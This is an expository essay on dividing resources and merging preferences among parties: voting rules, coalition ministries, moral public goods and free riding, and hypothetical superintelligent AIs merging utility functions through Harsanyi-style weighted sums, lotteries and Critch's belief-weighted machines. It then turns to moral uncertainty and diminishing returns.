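The conditional utilitarian rule keeps honesty and fairness but is not always efficient, because each person chooses the most popular outcome she likes without considering what the others choose. Aziz and colleagues construct an example in which a different mixture would give everyone in a group of 1,000 people more than three times as much. But the rule is always efficient when there are at most four people or at most three outcomes. It is also efficient when the outcomes lie on a line and each person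 likes an unbroken stretch of it, as might be true of legal codes.

Under the Nash product rule, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, but the rule is efficient and gives groups the strongest protection of the four. It always meets a standard called Core Fair Share, which requires that no group could do better by taking its proportional share of the time or money and using it as its members please. Aziz and colleagues note that an earlier paper by Fain, Goel and Munagala proves the same for more general preferences, including cases where people like some outcomes more than others.

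### Dividing ministries or compromising on each policy

Coalition governments regularly face a similar choice. Two parties that govern together can divide the ministries, with each party following its own program in the ministries it runs, or they can compromise on every policy. The laws apply to everyone either way, so the parties can divide only control over the laws.

Laver and Shepsle (1990), in *Coalitions and Cabinet Government*, proposed that parties divide the ministries because this makes their promises credible. They reasoned that anyone who knows which party holds a ministry can predict what the government will do about that ministry's issues. In later work they argued that ministers are too busy, and have too little access to specialists in other departments, to interfere much with their colleagues. In *Stable Governments and the Allocation of Policy Portfolios* (1990), David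 Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks developed a similar model and found that a stable government's policies need not be centrist.

Bäck, Müller and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ministerial Autonomy, Parliamentary Scrutiny and Government Reform Output in Parliamentary Democracies* that dividing the ministries can be worse for both parties than a compromise. Suppose party A wants both economic and social policy at 0, party B wants both at 1, and each party's loss on an issue is the square of the distance from its ideal. A holds the economic ministry and B holds the social one.

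| | Economic policy | Social policy | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party follows its own program | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both compromise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only B compromises | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Both parties prefer the compromise to the division, but each does best by following its own program whatever the other does. Bäck and colleagues point out that a minister can claim that new circumstances have made the agreed policy impractical, and her partners may not know enough to contradict her. The compromise therefore needs enforcement, while the division works even if each party does what it wants.

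The advantage of the compromise also depends on how losses grow with distance. If they grew in proportion to distance, both parties would be indifferent between the two deals, and if they leveled off, both would prefer to divide the ministries. The parties' priorities matter too. Suppose A cares three times as much about economic policy as about social policy and B has the opposite priorities. With squared losses, weighted 3 for the more important issue and 1 for the other, each party loses 1 whether they divide the ministries or meet halfway on both issues. The best deal sets economic policy at 0.25 and social policy at 0.75, which reduces each party's loss to 0.75.

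In *Parties and Policymaking in Multiparty Governments* (2014), Martin and Vanberg tested which model fits real governments by following 1,109 government bills through the parliaments of Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands between the early 1980s and the early 2000s. They couldn't directly measure where each law stood between the parties' positions, so they counted the articles parliament changed, added or deleted in each bill. They assumed that ministers introduce bills close to their own party's ideal, partly to show voters where they stand. If ministers control their own areas, the number of changes shouldn't depend on how far a minister's party is from its partners. If the coalition compromises, parliament should change a bill more the farther the minister's party is from the compromise position.

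Political scientists had placed each party on 20-point scales for five policy areas. Martin and Vanberg took the compromise to be the average of the coalition parties' positions, giving more weight to parties with more seats and to those that cared more about the issue. For a bill of average size, parliament changed about 5.4 articles when the minister's party was at the compromise position and 8.1 when it was four points away.

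They also considered whether the party in the middle of parliament decides policy whoever is in government. Taken alone, distance from this party also predicted more changes, but the effect disappeared when they accounted for distance from the coalition's compromise.

The result is good evidence against complete ministerial control, at least in these countries. It is weaker evidence about where policy ended up, because the number of changed articles is a poor measure of how important the changes were or which way they moved the law. Martin and Vanberg also chose parliaments with strong committees, which can question officials and rewrite bills, so coalition partners had the means to enforce a compromise.

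Later work supports the importance of enforcement. Martin and Vanberg (2020), in *Coalition government, legislative institutions, and public policy in parliamentary democracies*, compared changes in social protection in 15 countries and found that the legislature's strength significantly affects each coalition party's influence. Their theory predicts that policy will be a compromise where parliament can enforce the parties' bargains and will follow the preferences of the minister's party where it cannot.

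Bäck and colleagues found a more complicated pattern in over 2,000 important economic and social reforms in nine Western European countries from 1985 to 2005. They reasoned that a government will pass more reforms if whoever controls policy strongly disagrees with the policies left by the last government. In countries with the weakest parliaments, a one-unit shift in the position of the responsible minister's party was associated with about nine more reforms, compared with an average of 12.7. In countries with strong parliaments, the same shift made practically no difference.

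But strong parliaments didn't give the coalition as a whole more influence over the number of reforms. Bäck and colleagues infer that ministers who expect close scrutiny shelve proposals they would have to water down. Parliament can amend a minister's bill, but it has much more trouble writing one itself if the minister never introduces it. Enforcement may therefore stop a party from imposing its own program but leave the old policy in place instead of producing the agreed compromise.

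Holding a ministry can still matter in a country with a strong parliament. Schermann and Ennser-Jedenastik (2013) examined more than 1,100 election pledges under three Austrian coalition governments and found that control of the ministry and inclusion in the coalition agreement both significantly affected whether a party fulfilled its pledge. But according to *Does it matter who is in charge?* (2025), the evidence on ministries and pledges is mixed. Real coalitions seem to both divide ministries and compromise on policy, and they compromise more when each party can check what the other is doing.

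### Moral public goods

Parties with different main goals may still share a minor one. Moral public goods, such as the relief of poverty or the protection of nature, are things many parties value for moral reasons, whoever pays for them. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that he benefited equally from the relief of poverty whether he or someone else paid for it. People might therefore be willing to contribute only if everyone else did.

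Suppose that N people have equal resources, and that each has the utility function

x + m·y

where x is her spending on her own good, y is everyone's total spending on the common good, and m is a number below 1. If she moves a dollar to the common good alone, she loses 1 and gains m, so she won't do it. If all N people agree to move a dollar each, she still loses 1 but gains N·m. The deal therefore helps everyone once N is greater than 1/m, and because everything is linear, they should then spend all their resources on the common good. At exactly 1/m they are indifferent.

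For example, suppose four parties have 25 star systems each. Each cares mostly about its own project but would get 0.3 as much value from a system that preserves ancient forests, wherever it is. Each party gets 25 if they all keep to their own projects, but 30 if they use all 100 systems for forests. Two such parties with 50 systems each would do better to keep to their own projects, since the forests would give them only 30 each. Our original A and B have no such deal, because neither wants anything except bliss or wisdom.

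The arithmetic for a moral public good is the same as for a hybrid good worth m to every party. A hybrid of demanding ideals becomes harder to find as more parties join, but a moral public good only has to satisfy a goal the parties already share, so more parties make the deal better.

Forethought illustrates this with a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill her galaxy with simulations of herself or with "consensium", Forethought's term for something everyone values, such as flourishing civilizations. Each values a galaxy of her own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium and places almost no value on other people's simulations. Here m is 1/1,000, so a deal to fill every galaxy with consensium becomes worthwhile with more than 1,000 people. With a million, each person gives up one galaxy of her own simulations and gets a million galaxies of consensium,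 which she values a thousand times as much as what she gave up.

If people in this example valued consensium a hundred times less, they would still spend everything on it, and the deal would still make each of them ten times better off. Forethought concludes that it may matter little how selfish people are, as long as they care somewhat about the same thing. It then matters a great deal what that thing is, since people could also agree on something worthless or cruel.

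### Ten billion people with 100 trillion dollars

Forethought's more detailed example has 10 billion people and total wealth of $100 trillion. Besides simulations and consensium, each person needs basic goods such as food and shelter, which have diminishing returns. Her utility is

√x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g

where x is her spending on basics, y is her spending on simulations of herself, and g is total spending on consensium. She values her own simulations 5 billion times as much as consensium, so the threshold is 5 billion people.

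If she spends $x on basics, the last dollar adds 1/(2√x) to her utility. At $400, this equals 0.025, the same as a dollar of simulations. Without coordination, each person therefore spends $400 of their $10,000 on basics and the other $9,600 on simulations. If all 10 billion people coordinate, everyone else contributes a dollar for each dollar she contributes, and together these dollars add 10 billion × 0.000000000005 = 0.05 to her utility. A dollar of simulations adds less, so she stops buying them. She also cuts her spending on basics to $100, where the last dollar adds 0.05 too.

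| Who decides | Basics | Simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination raises each person's utility from 260 to 505. Spending on consensium goes from nothing to 99 percent of all wealth, but utility only about doubles because the population is only twice the threshold. With 4 billion people, coordination would fund no consensium.

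The number of people required therefore depends on m, which nobody knows. In its essay on moral diversity, Forethought guesses that m lies between one in a million and 1, with every power of ten in that range equally likely. A group of 1,000 powerholders would then have an even chance of reaching the threshold, and a million would almost certainly reach it. Forethought doubts that m would often be much lower, partly because an extremely weak preference may be indistinguishable from none.

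### Free riding

Even above the threshold, everyone has a reason not to contribute. In the example with a million galaxies, a person who breaks the deal gains a galaxy of her own simulations and loses one galaxy of consensium out of a million. She values the galaxy she loses a thousandth as much as the one she gains. If everyone reasons this way, nobody contributes to the common good.

Governments solve this problem by taxing people. Forethought therefore favors a wide distribution of power combined with a government that can tax people for the common goods they vote for. It argues against a world of millions of independent territories with no way to make anyone contribute. A drawback of taxation is that a minority may have to pay for goods it doesn't value while the goods it prefers go unfunded. Social norms are less coercive, but Forethought expects them to work best in communities of hundreds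 or thousands of people.

Voluntary contracts would avoid the compulsion. Under an assurance contract, for instance, people pay only if enough others agree to pay. One person who doesn't value the good can block a contract that everyone must sign, while a 90 percent threshold lets each person hope to be among the 10 percent who get the good without paying. Forethought analyzed one such contract and found that larger groups were more likely to fund the good, because the added gains outweighed the added difficulty of coordinating. It warns that this may not hold for other mechanisms.

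Forethought at first expected superintelligent AI to make voluntary deals work, since it could make negotiation easier and help people make binding commitments. It became less optimistic because people can still pretend not to value the good. Advanced technology might even let them change their values before the negotiations so that they truly don't value it.

Forethought's other answer relies on evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that the universe may contain vast numbers of distant agents who reason in similar ways, so that one agent's choice is evidence about what the others choose. If an agent spends a dollar on simulations of herself, the similar agents probably spend theirs on simulations of themselves, which she doesn't value unless they are exact copies of her. If she funds consensium, they probably fund it too, and she values all of it. She can't expect to free-ride,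 because keeping her dollar would be evidence that the others kept theirs. Even a single ruler might therefore fund consensium. But this works only for people who accept such reasoning, and the essay's contributors disagree about how much it would multiply the value of each dollar.

### When coordination or shared power doesn't help

The threshold also depends on the shape of people's preferences. Forethought notes that many people today seem to give away a fixed fraction of their income. When they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought, they rarely give a much larger share. If people behave this way, neither making the common good cheaper through coordination nor spreading power more widely will increase what they spend on it.

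Forethought shows that such a person could contain two equally powerful parts, one selfish and one altruistic, that reach a Nash bargain over her budget. But it notes in a footnote that the altruistic part in this model cares about how much she gives, not the total the common good receives, so the good is no longer really public.

Coordination would matter again if she cared about total spending on the common good. Suppose her utility is 0.95 ln x + 0.05 ln y, where y is now that total. A million such people acting separately would give, in total, about 5 percent of one person's budget, because each would rely on the others. If they coordinated, each would give 5 percent of their own budget. The objection therefore applies to people who want to have given a certain amount, rather than to people who want the common good to exist.

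Diminishing returns to private spending create a different problem. A single ruler soon has all the private goods she wants and may spend the rest on the common good, while many people with small budgets are still buying their own private goods. Suppose each person's utility is √x + m·y, where x is her private spending and y is total spending on the common good. If 100 people act separately and can afford it, each spends as much on herself as the ruler would, so their private spending totals 100 times the ruler's. If they coordinate, each spends one ten-thousandth as much on herself as the ruler would, so their private spending totals one hundredth of the ruler's, leaving more for the common good.

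This advantage can disappear if people are completely satisfied beyond some point. Suppose each person wants only one star system for herself, which she values at 1, and values each system used for the common good at 0.005. A ruler with 100 systems keeps one and uses 99 for the common good. If 100 people have one system each and agree to pool them for the common good, each gains only 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 and gives up a system worth 1 to her, so they all keep their own. Forethought acknowledges that distributing power more widely can reduce common spending in such cases. For every kind of preference it examined, however, coordination either increased common spending or left it unchanged.

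### Smaller coalitions

People may also gain more by cooperating with a smaller group that shares more of their values. Forethought's example is a nationalist who values a unit of resources at 1 if it produces simulations of herself, 0.01 if it benefits her nation, and 0.0001 if it produces consensium. A deal with 1 billion fellow nationalists is worth 1 billion × 0.01 = 10 million to her for each unit she contributes. A deal with all 10 billion people is worth 10 billion × 0.0001 = 1 million, so she prefers the national deal.

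The threshold explains this if we treat nations as the parties. Suppose the world consists of ten such nations, whose members value consensium a hundredth as much as their national good. A global deal would beat separate national deals only if there were more than 100 nations of this size.

Adding people can make such side deals more attractive, according to a footnote in Forethought's essay on moral diversity, but the footnote's figures need correcting. In its example, people value national glory at 80 percent of their private good and hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, at 11 percent. Ten people from ten nations prefer to fund hedonium, which is worth 10 × 0.11 = 1.1 to each. According to the footnote, 20 people, two from each nation, would switch to national glory. But glory would be worth 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 to each of them, and hedonium 20 × 0.11 = 2.2. The switch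 does happen with ten people from five nations, because glory is then worth 1.6 to each and hedonium only 1.1.

Forethought replies that people in smaller coalitions still get more of what they value than they would alone. It isn't clear that this is bad unless some values are objectively better than others. Some coalitions could fund things that others dislike, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. Forethought doesn't expect this to outweigh the gains, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. It worries more that a group with a shared goal is easier to threaten, which could be bad for anyone who cares mainly about avoiding the worst outcomes.

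A world government could override the national coalitions by taxing everyone to fund consensium, but this would fail the Core Fair Share test from the broadcasting example. If one of the ten nations took back its tenth of the budget and spent it on its national good, its members would get ten times the value they get when the whole budget is spent on consensium.

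## Merging the parties' utility functions into one

In the deals described so far, the parties remain separate agents. Superintelligent AI systems might instead be able to build a single successor that pursues both sets of values, then hand everything over to it. Writers on AI call this a values handshake.

Scott Alexander describes such a merger in his essay *The Hour I First Believed*. An AI from Earth wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and an AI from the Andromeda Galaxy wants to turn it into thumbtacks. A war would use up resources that could have become paperclips or thumbtacks, and it might leave the winner too weak to resist a third party. The loser might also do terrible damage before it was beaten. If both AIs can predict that the paperclip AI has a 60 percent chance of winning, they have little reason to fight. They could instead replace themselves with a successor that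 converts the universe "to paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix". Alexander thinks this is better than dividing the universe by treaty, because a single AI could put each resource to its best use without trading, and outsiders would face a united front.

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared AIs' choice between trading and merging to the same choice for companies. Companies that trade with each other have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but the owners then have to keep their managers working in the owners' interests. Two AIs could avoid this second problem too by building a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions. They would only need to check the new AI while they were building it. Dai suggested that a society of AIs might merge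 into one for this reason.

### Why the successor might make only paperclips

A weighted average of two utility functions doesn't necessarily produce a mixture of what the two parties want. Suppose both AIs have linear returns and the two items cost the same. If the successor uses a fraction x of all resources for paperclips and the rest for thumbtacks, the weighted sum is

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x

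The merged utility is highest when x = 1, so the successor makes only paperclips. The weights determine how much a paperclip counts compared with a thumbtack, not how many of each to make. The thumbtack AI would certainly get nothing from the merger but would have a 40 percent chance of getting everything in a war, so it should refuse to merge on these terms.

Equal weights don't solve the problem. The successor would then be indifferent between all mixtures, so the smallest difference in cost would determine what it makes. If thumbtacks were 1 percent cheaper, it would make only thumbtacks.

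The weighted sum does better when the resources differ. In the earlier example, a bright star system was worth 3 to A and 1 to B, and a dim one was worth 1 to A and 2 to B. With weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, a bright system counts for 1.8 if it is used according to A's values and 0.4 if it is used according to B's. A dim one counts for 0.6 under A's values and 0.8 under B's. The successor therefore uses the bright systems for bliss and the dim ones for wisdom, the same division the parties would have reached by trading.

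A hybrid good doesn't always lead to a sensible compromise. Suppose the systems are all alike again, and a blend of bliss and wisdom is worth 0.55 to each party. If A has a 60 percent chance of winning a fight and B has a 40 percent chance, the Nash bargaining solution uses about 81 of the 100 systems for the blend and the other 19 purely for bliss. A gets 64 and B gets 44, so both do better than by fighting. But a successor with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would use every system for bliss, which scores 60, against 55 for blending them all. With equal weights, it would blend everything, and A would get only 55, less than it could expect from a fight. No weights would make the successor prefer the deal the parties would have negotiated. At best, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, it is indifferent between that deal and any other mix of blended and bliss-only systems.

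### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The usual reason for merging utility functions by a weighted sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that each party maximizes expected utility, that the successor does too, and that they all assign the same probabilities to events. It also assumes that if every party likes one lottery at least as much as another, so does the successor. Then the successor's utility function must be a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, apart from an arbitrary choice of zero point and unit. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* uses a version of this theorem to work out how agents in distant parts of the universe could cooperate.

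To see why, suppose one outcome is worth nothing to either party, a second is worth 1 to A and nothing to B, and a third is worth 1 to B and nothing to A. Suppose the successor values these at 0, a and b. Now consider any other outcome, such as one worth 0.3 to A and 0.5 to B. Both parties are indifferent between this and a lottery with a 30 percent chance of the second outcome, a 50 percent chance of the third and a 20 percent chance of the first, so the successor must be indifferent too. Because it maximizes expected utility, it must value both the lottery and the outcome at 0.3a + 0.5b, where a and b are the weights.

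Oesterheld notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained an error, but that later authors found correct proofs. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and even allows one party to have all the weight. Harsanyi favored equal weights, but this requires a common unit for different parties' utilities, which is controversial.

*Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* presents the result as a reason for ethics to take a utilitarian form. Parties to a bargain may be more reluctant to accept the assumption that the successor maximizes expected utility. Such an agent never considers a coin toss between two outcomes better than both of them. But if A and B are equally powerful, they might want a successor that considers a fair toss better than giving everything to A or everything to B. A weighted sum can't express this preference, so the parties have to deal with fairness in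 some other way.

### Three repairs

One way is to hold a lottery before the successor starts work. With 60 percent probability, the AIs give it a utility function that counts only paperclips, and otherwise they give it one that counts only thumbtacks. Each AI has the same chance of getting everything as it would in a war, without having to fight. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) includes this option in a model of two parties who jointly build a machine. The machine can randomly choose between two plans at the start and follow the chosen one from then on.

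On a graph of the two parties' expected utilities, the efficient deals form a frontier. Wherever the frontier curves outward or has a corner, each point is the unique maximum of some weighted sum of the two utilities. But along a straight stretch, a weighted sum is either highest at one end or the same at every point, so the parties need a lottery between the ends to be sure of reaching a point in the middle. In the example of the hybrid worth 0.55, an 81 percent chance of blending everything and a 19 percent chance of using everything for bliss would give A and B the same expected utilities as the Nash solution.

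A lottery can help even when no mixture would. Suppose each AI wants at least 60 percent of the universe and places no value on a smaller share. At most one of them can succeed, so a random choice is the only way to give both a chance. But the lottery ends with all paperclips or all thumbtacks, not Alexander's mixed world. The losing AI would also have a strong incentive to break the agreement, so both need to give up their resources before the draw.

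Another repair is to have the successor maximize a product instead of a sum. With the same weights as exponents, the product is

x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4

which is highest at exactly x = 0.6. This does produce a 60-40 mix, and it is the Nash solution with unequal bargaining power when both AIs would get nothing without a deal.

When outcomes are uncertain, maximizing the expected product of the two AIs' utilities can make the successor reject a gamble that both AIs prefer. Suppose a risky project would increase total resources by 10 percent but leave them usable only for paperclips, with 60 percent probability, or only for thumbtacks, with 40 percent. The paperclip AI would expect the equivalent of 66 percent of the original resources and the thumbtack AI 44 percent, so both would prefer the project to a sure 60-40 split. But one AI gets nothing under either outcome, so the product is always zero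 and the successor would refuse. This violates Harsanyi's rule about unanimous preferences. The successor would accept the project if it instead maximized the product of the two AIs' expected utilities. However, it would then no longer be an expected-utility maximizer, and it would have to stick to its original plan even if the product, recalculated later, favored a different one.

The third repair relies on the AIs having diminishing returns, in which case even a weighted sum can produce a mixture. With square-root returns, the successor maximizes 0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x) and uses about 69 percent of the resources for paperclips. With logarithmic returns, it uses 60 percent.

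| What the successor maximizes | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, linear returns | 100% | 0% |
| One AI's utility, chosen by a 60-40 lottery | All with 60% probability | All with 40% probability |
| Weighted product, linear returns | 60% | 40% |
| Weighted sum, square-root returns | 69% | 31% |
| Weighted sum, logarithmic returns | 60% | 40% |

If the AIs' returns are linear, Critch suggests changing their utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves and the weights can select a point on it. The AIs would then need to choose the weights very carefully. Suppose each AI's returns fall steadily, so that the last unit of resources is worth 2 percent less to it than the first. If the paperclip AI's weight is 0.6 and the other's is 0.4, the successor still makes only paperclips. It makes a mixture only if the paperclip AI's weight is between about 0.495 and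 0.505, and devoting 60 percent of resources to paperclips requires a weight of about 0.501. The AIs therefore have to decide on an outcome first and then work out which weights produce it, rather than simply using their chances of winning a war as the weights.

### Parties who disagree about the facts

The theorem also depends on the assumption that everyone agrees about probabilities. Critch gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. The cake will look red or green to the robot's sensors. Alice is 90 percent sure it will look red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green.

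If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this plan, but no robot that maximizes a weighted sum with fixed weights will carry it out. Whatever color the cake looks, such a robot halves it if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, and otherwise gives it all to one of them.

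Critch proves that an efficient machine must evaluate each party's utility using that party's own beliefs, and must shift the weights toward whoever better predicts what the machine observes. After each observation, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given the observation. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has nine times Bob's weight, so she gets the whole cake. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change and the result is the same as Harsanyi's.

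By contrast, Dai originally proposed averaging the AIs' beliefs as well as their utility functions. With equal weights, a robot built this way would assign red and green equal probability and halve the cake, so Alice and Bob would get 20 each instead of an expected 27.

In effect, Alice and Bob divide control across possible futures. Alice values control of the future in which the cake looks red nine times as much as control of the other future, and Bob does the reverse. They trade the two futures just as A and B traded bright and dim systems. A merger can therefore involve a kind of division even when a single remaining AI controls every resource.

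Small disagreements can matter a lot over time. Suppose Alice gives each cake a 60 percent chance of looking red and Bob gives it 40 percent. Every red cake multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 1.5, and every green one divides it by 1.5. Bob agreed to this because he expected to gain from it. But once the robot has seen ten more red cakes than green ones, Alice's weight relative to Bob's has grown by a factor of about 58.

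The result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she should try to learn from him before betting against him. Critch also warns that the parties may misreport their beliefs to get better terms. Tomasik hopes that very rational agents will mostly resolve their factual disagreements, because each should treat the other's beliefs as evidence. If he is right, the weights would rarely move far, and the AIs would still need another way to avoid a universe of only paperclips.

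### One person torn between moral theories

A single person can face a similar problem if she isn't sure which moral theory is correct. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She is 60 percent confident in a theory that favors global health charities and 40 percent confident in one that favors protecting future generations from climate change. Suppose that, on each theory, a dollar for its preferred cause does five times as much good as a dollar for the other.

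If h percent of the money goes to health, the result is worth 100 + 4h on the first theory and 500 − 4h on the second. Weighting these by her confidence in each theory gives 260 + 0.8h, which is highest when h is 100. She should therefore give everything to health, just as the merged AI made only paperclips.

Lloyd proposes treating each theory as an agent who owns a share of a person's resources equal to her confidence in that theory. The agents may spend their shares as they like or trade with each other. In this case they have nothing to trade, so 60 percent of the money goes to health and 40 percent to the climate. But suppose the person must choose a career as well as a charity. If her working hours matter more to the climate theory and her donations matter more to the health theory, the two agents can trade time for money.

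The Nash solution also gives a 60-40 split when both theories value money linearly. But health gets only about half if, under the health theory, value rises with the square root of the money, and the fallback without a deal is a lottery weighted by her confidence in each theory. Lloyd objects that a theory's attitude to risk shouldn't reduce its share.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, point out that some philanthropists already seem to divide billions of dollars in proportion to their confidence in different moral views. They defend a similar "moral marketplace", but show that simple proportional division can produce very bad results. In one example, Jane has equal confidence in total utilitarianism, which favors creating more happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people harms them. If she gives half her money to a fertility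 program and half to contraception, the two cancel out. Under either theory, protecting children from malaria is good, but only 30 percent as good as funding the program that theory favors. Agents bargaining for the two theories would therefore agree to spend everything on malaria nets.

The nets are a hybrid good worth only 0.3 to each agent. For A and B, a hybrid had to be worth more than 0.5 to each, because neither minded how the other used its share. Jane's agents oppose each other's projects, so a hybrid worth much less to them is enough. If she had 70 percent confidence in total utilitarianism, the effects of simple division would no longer cancel out, and the Nash solution would give about a third of her money to the fertility program and the rest to nets.

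The main argument for the weighted sum is that people should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. Suppose a doctor has 100 patients and two medicines, only one of which works. If the first has a 60 percent chance of working, giving it to everyone cures 60 patients on average, while a 60-40 split cures only 52. Lloyd concedes that proportional choices are often mistakes in such cases. For example, investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds. But Lloyd replies that, in the moral case, the intuition in favor of dividing the money survives reflection.

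Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the doctor can count cures on a single scale, but different moral theories may have no common scale. A weighted sum also lets a very unlikely theory determine the whole decision if the stakes are high enough according to that theory. Someone with almost no faith in a religion might have to give everything to saving souls instead of lives, because a soul is vastly more valuable according to the religion. Division avoids this because exaggerating a theory's stakes doesn't increase its share. Kaczmarek and colleagues also think the aim should be a good compromise between the theories rather than the best gamble on which one is true.

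The case for dividing resources is stronger when the parties are real agents than when they are the banker's moral theories. The banker may accept a gamble because she wants to do what is right, whichever theory is correct. B has no similar reason to accept a universe full of bliss, and it can refuse the merger, which a theory can't do. A and B's starting positions also depend on what they could get without a deal. No fact about the world determines what would happen if the banker's theories failed to agree, so Lloyd has to assume that each one starts with a proportional share.

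### Separate regions or one payload

A merger also has to be enforceable. Tomasik thinks factions could most easily divide the reachable universe into regions, or agree on one payload to send everywhere, before anyone launches the first self-replicating probes.

Separate regions are hard to monitor at such distances. The Virgo Supercluster, which contains the Milky Way, is about 110 million light-years across, so a message from its edge would take 55 million years to reach the center. The factions could send inspectors to each other's galaxies, but Tomasik asks what would stop the locals from destroying them. It might also be impossible to prove later that the inspectors had been able to inspect freely. He suggests that a balance of factions within every galaxy might work better, because each could keep the others in check locally.

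With a common payload, the factions can do most of the checking at launch. Dai similarly argues that it should be easier to verify a new, merged AI during its construction than to prove what code an existing AI is running. This advantage depends on the factions understanding what they are building. If an AI's values are spread throughout a neural network, there may be no separate utility function to inspect or copy. It might then be easier to see where a probe is going than to tell what it values, which would favor separate regions.

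Separate regions also need less checking if the deal only sets their borders, since each faction already wants to run its own region by its own values. Checking matters more if each faction has promised to do something for the other inside its region, such as making a blissful society a little wiser.

The common payload has to keep working long after the last inspection. Tomasik doubts that AI systems could reliably preserve their goals for billions of years while learning and changing. Copies of the payload in galaxies that can't communicate might develop different values and eventually come into conflict. The factions also need to agree on more than the weights, because a payload that maximizes 0.6 times paperclips plus 0.4 times thumbtacks could work perfectly and still fill every galaxy with paperclips.

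## How fast returns diminish for people and for AI systems

A merged AI may make a mixture or fill every galaxy with paperclips, depending partly on how fast its makers' returns diminish. Experiments and surveys give some idea of this for people and AI systems today, but there is no evidence from agents with resources on the scale of a galaxy.

### How people value larger amounts today

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury offered people ten choices between a safer gamble, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10 percent in the first choice to 100 percent in the last. Someone with linear returns would choose the safer gamble four times and then switch. The participants chose it about five times on average, and about seven times when the prizes were 90 times larger.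 When the larger prizes were hypothetical, people were hardly more cautious than with small ones.

Diminishing returns to wealth can't explain all of this caution. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin considered someone who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich she is. He showed that if diminishing returns are her only reason, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so people's reluctance to risk small sums probably has other causes too, such as a special dislike of losses. That reluctance is therefore a poor guide to how they would value a second galaxy.

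Moral judgments often seem to have even steeper diminishing returns. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Each person saw only one of three numbers, and the average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Taken literally, these answers mean that people are satiable and have nearly all they want once 2,000 birds are safe, but many may have pictured a single oil-soaked bird without thinking about how many there were. Those people would probably revise their answers if a friend pointed out the number, whereas people who really thought 2,000 birds were enough would not.

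People also tend to give away a steady share of their income. Charitable giving in the United States has stayed at roughly 2 percent of the economy for decades, while income per person has more than doubled after inflation. We would expect a fixed share if returns were logarithmic. Each doubling would then be worth as much as the one before, so going from 1 percent of the galaxies to all of them would be worth the same as going from an income of $1,000 to one of $100,000. But steady giving could also come from habit, or from religious rules such as the tithe.

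All of this evidence comes from people who, as Forethought points out, have done very little moral reflection. It compares them to walkers who set off from the same spot and are still close together after 10 metres, which is little evidence of where they will be after 100 miles. Reflection could change both what people want and how much.

### Why very rich people might act linearly

Forethought argues that people who become extremely wealthy will soon satisfy any wants that have diminishing returns, so any linear wants they have will determine most of their spending. Suppose a woman's utility is ln x + y/1,000,000, where x is her spending on herself and y is her spending on new flourishing societies. An extra dollar adds about 1/x to her utility if she spends it on herself and 1/1,000,000 if she spends it on new societies, so she spends her first $1 million on herself and the rest on new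 societies. If she has less than $1 million, nobody could tell from her budget that she has a linear want, but if she has $10 billion, she spends 99.99 percent of it on new societies.

The example shows that today's budgets can't rule out linear wants, but they can't establish that people have them either. If her returns to both kinds of spending were logarithmic, she would give away the same share of her wealth however rich she became. Wants that look linear may also satiate eventually. For example, someone who wants more societies may mainly want variety, and the millionth society might add little that the others lacked.

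One argument for linear returns comes from population ethics. It relies on separability, the principle that the value of adding people doesn't depend on distant people whom the addition doesn't affect. The philosopher Derek Parfit observed that research into ancient Egypt can't be relevant to whether we should have children, but it would be relevant if the value of new lives depended on how well the ancient Egyptians had lived. If A accepts separability and its blissful galaxies are all alike and far apart, the thousandth galaxy adds as much value as the first, so A's returns are linear.

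Many people would reject separability on reflection. They might think it much worse to lose the last inhabited galaxy than to lose one of a billion. Even a party that accepts separability may not have linear returns in the sense that matters for gambles. Suppose it only requires that its choices between gambles not depend on how much bliss exists elsewhere. A linear utility function meets this requirement, but so does 1 − e^(−aw), where w is total bliss and a is a positive number, and this function has steeply diminishing returns. Adding a background amount of bliss b multiplies e^(−aw), the part of the utility that varies, by the constant e^(−ab), which leaves every choice the same.

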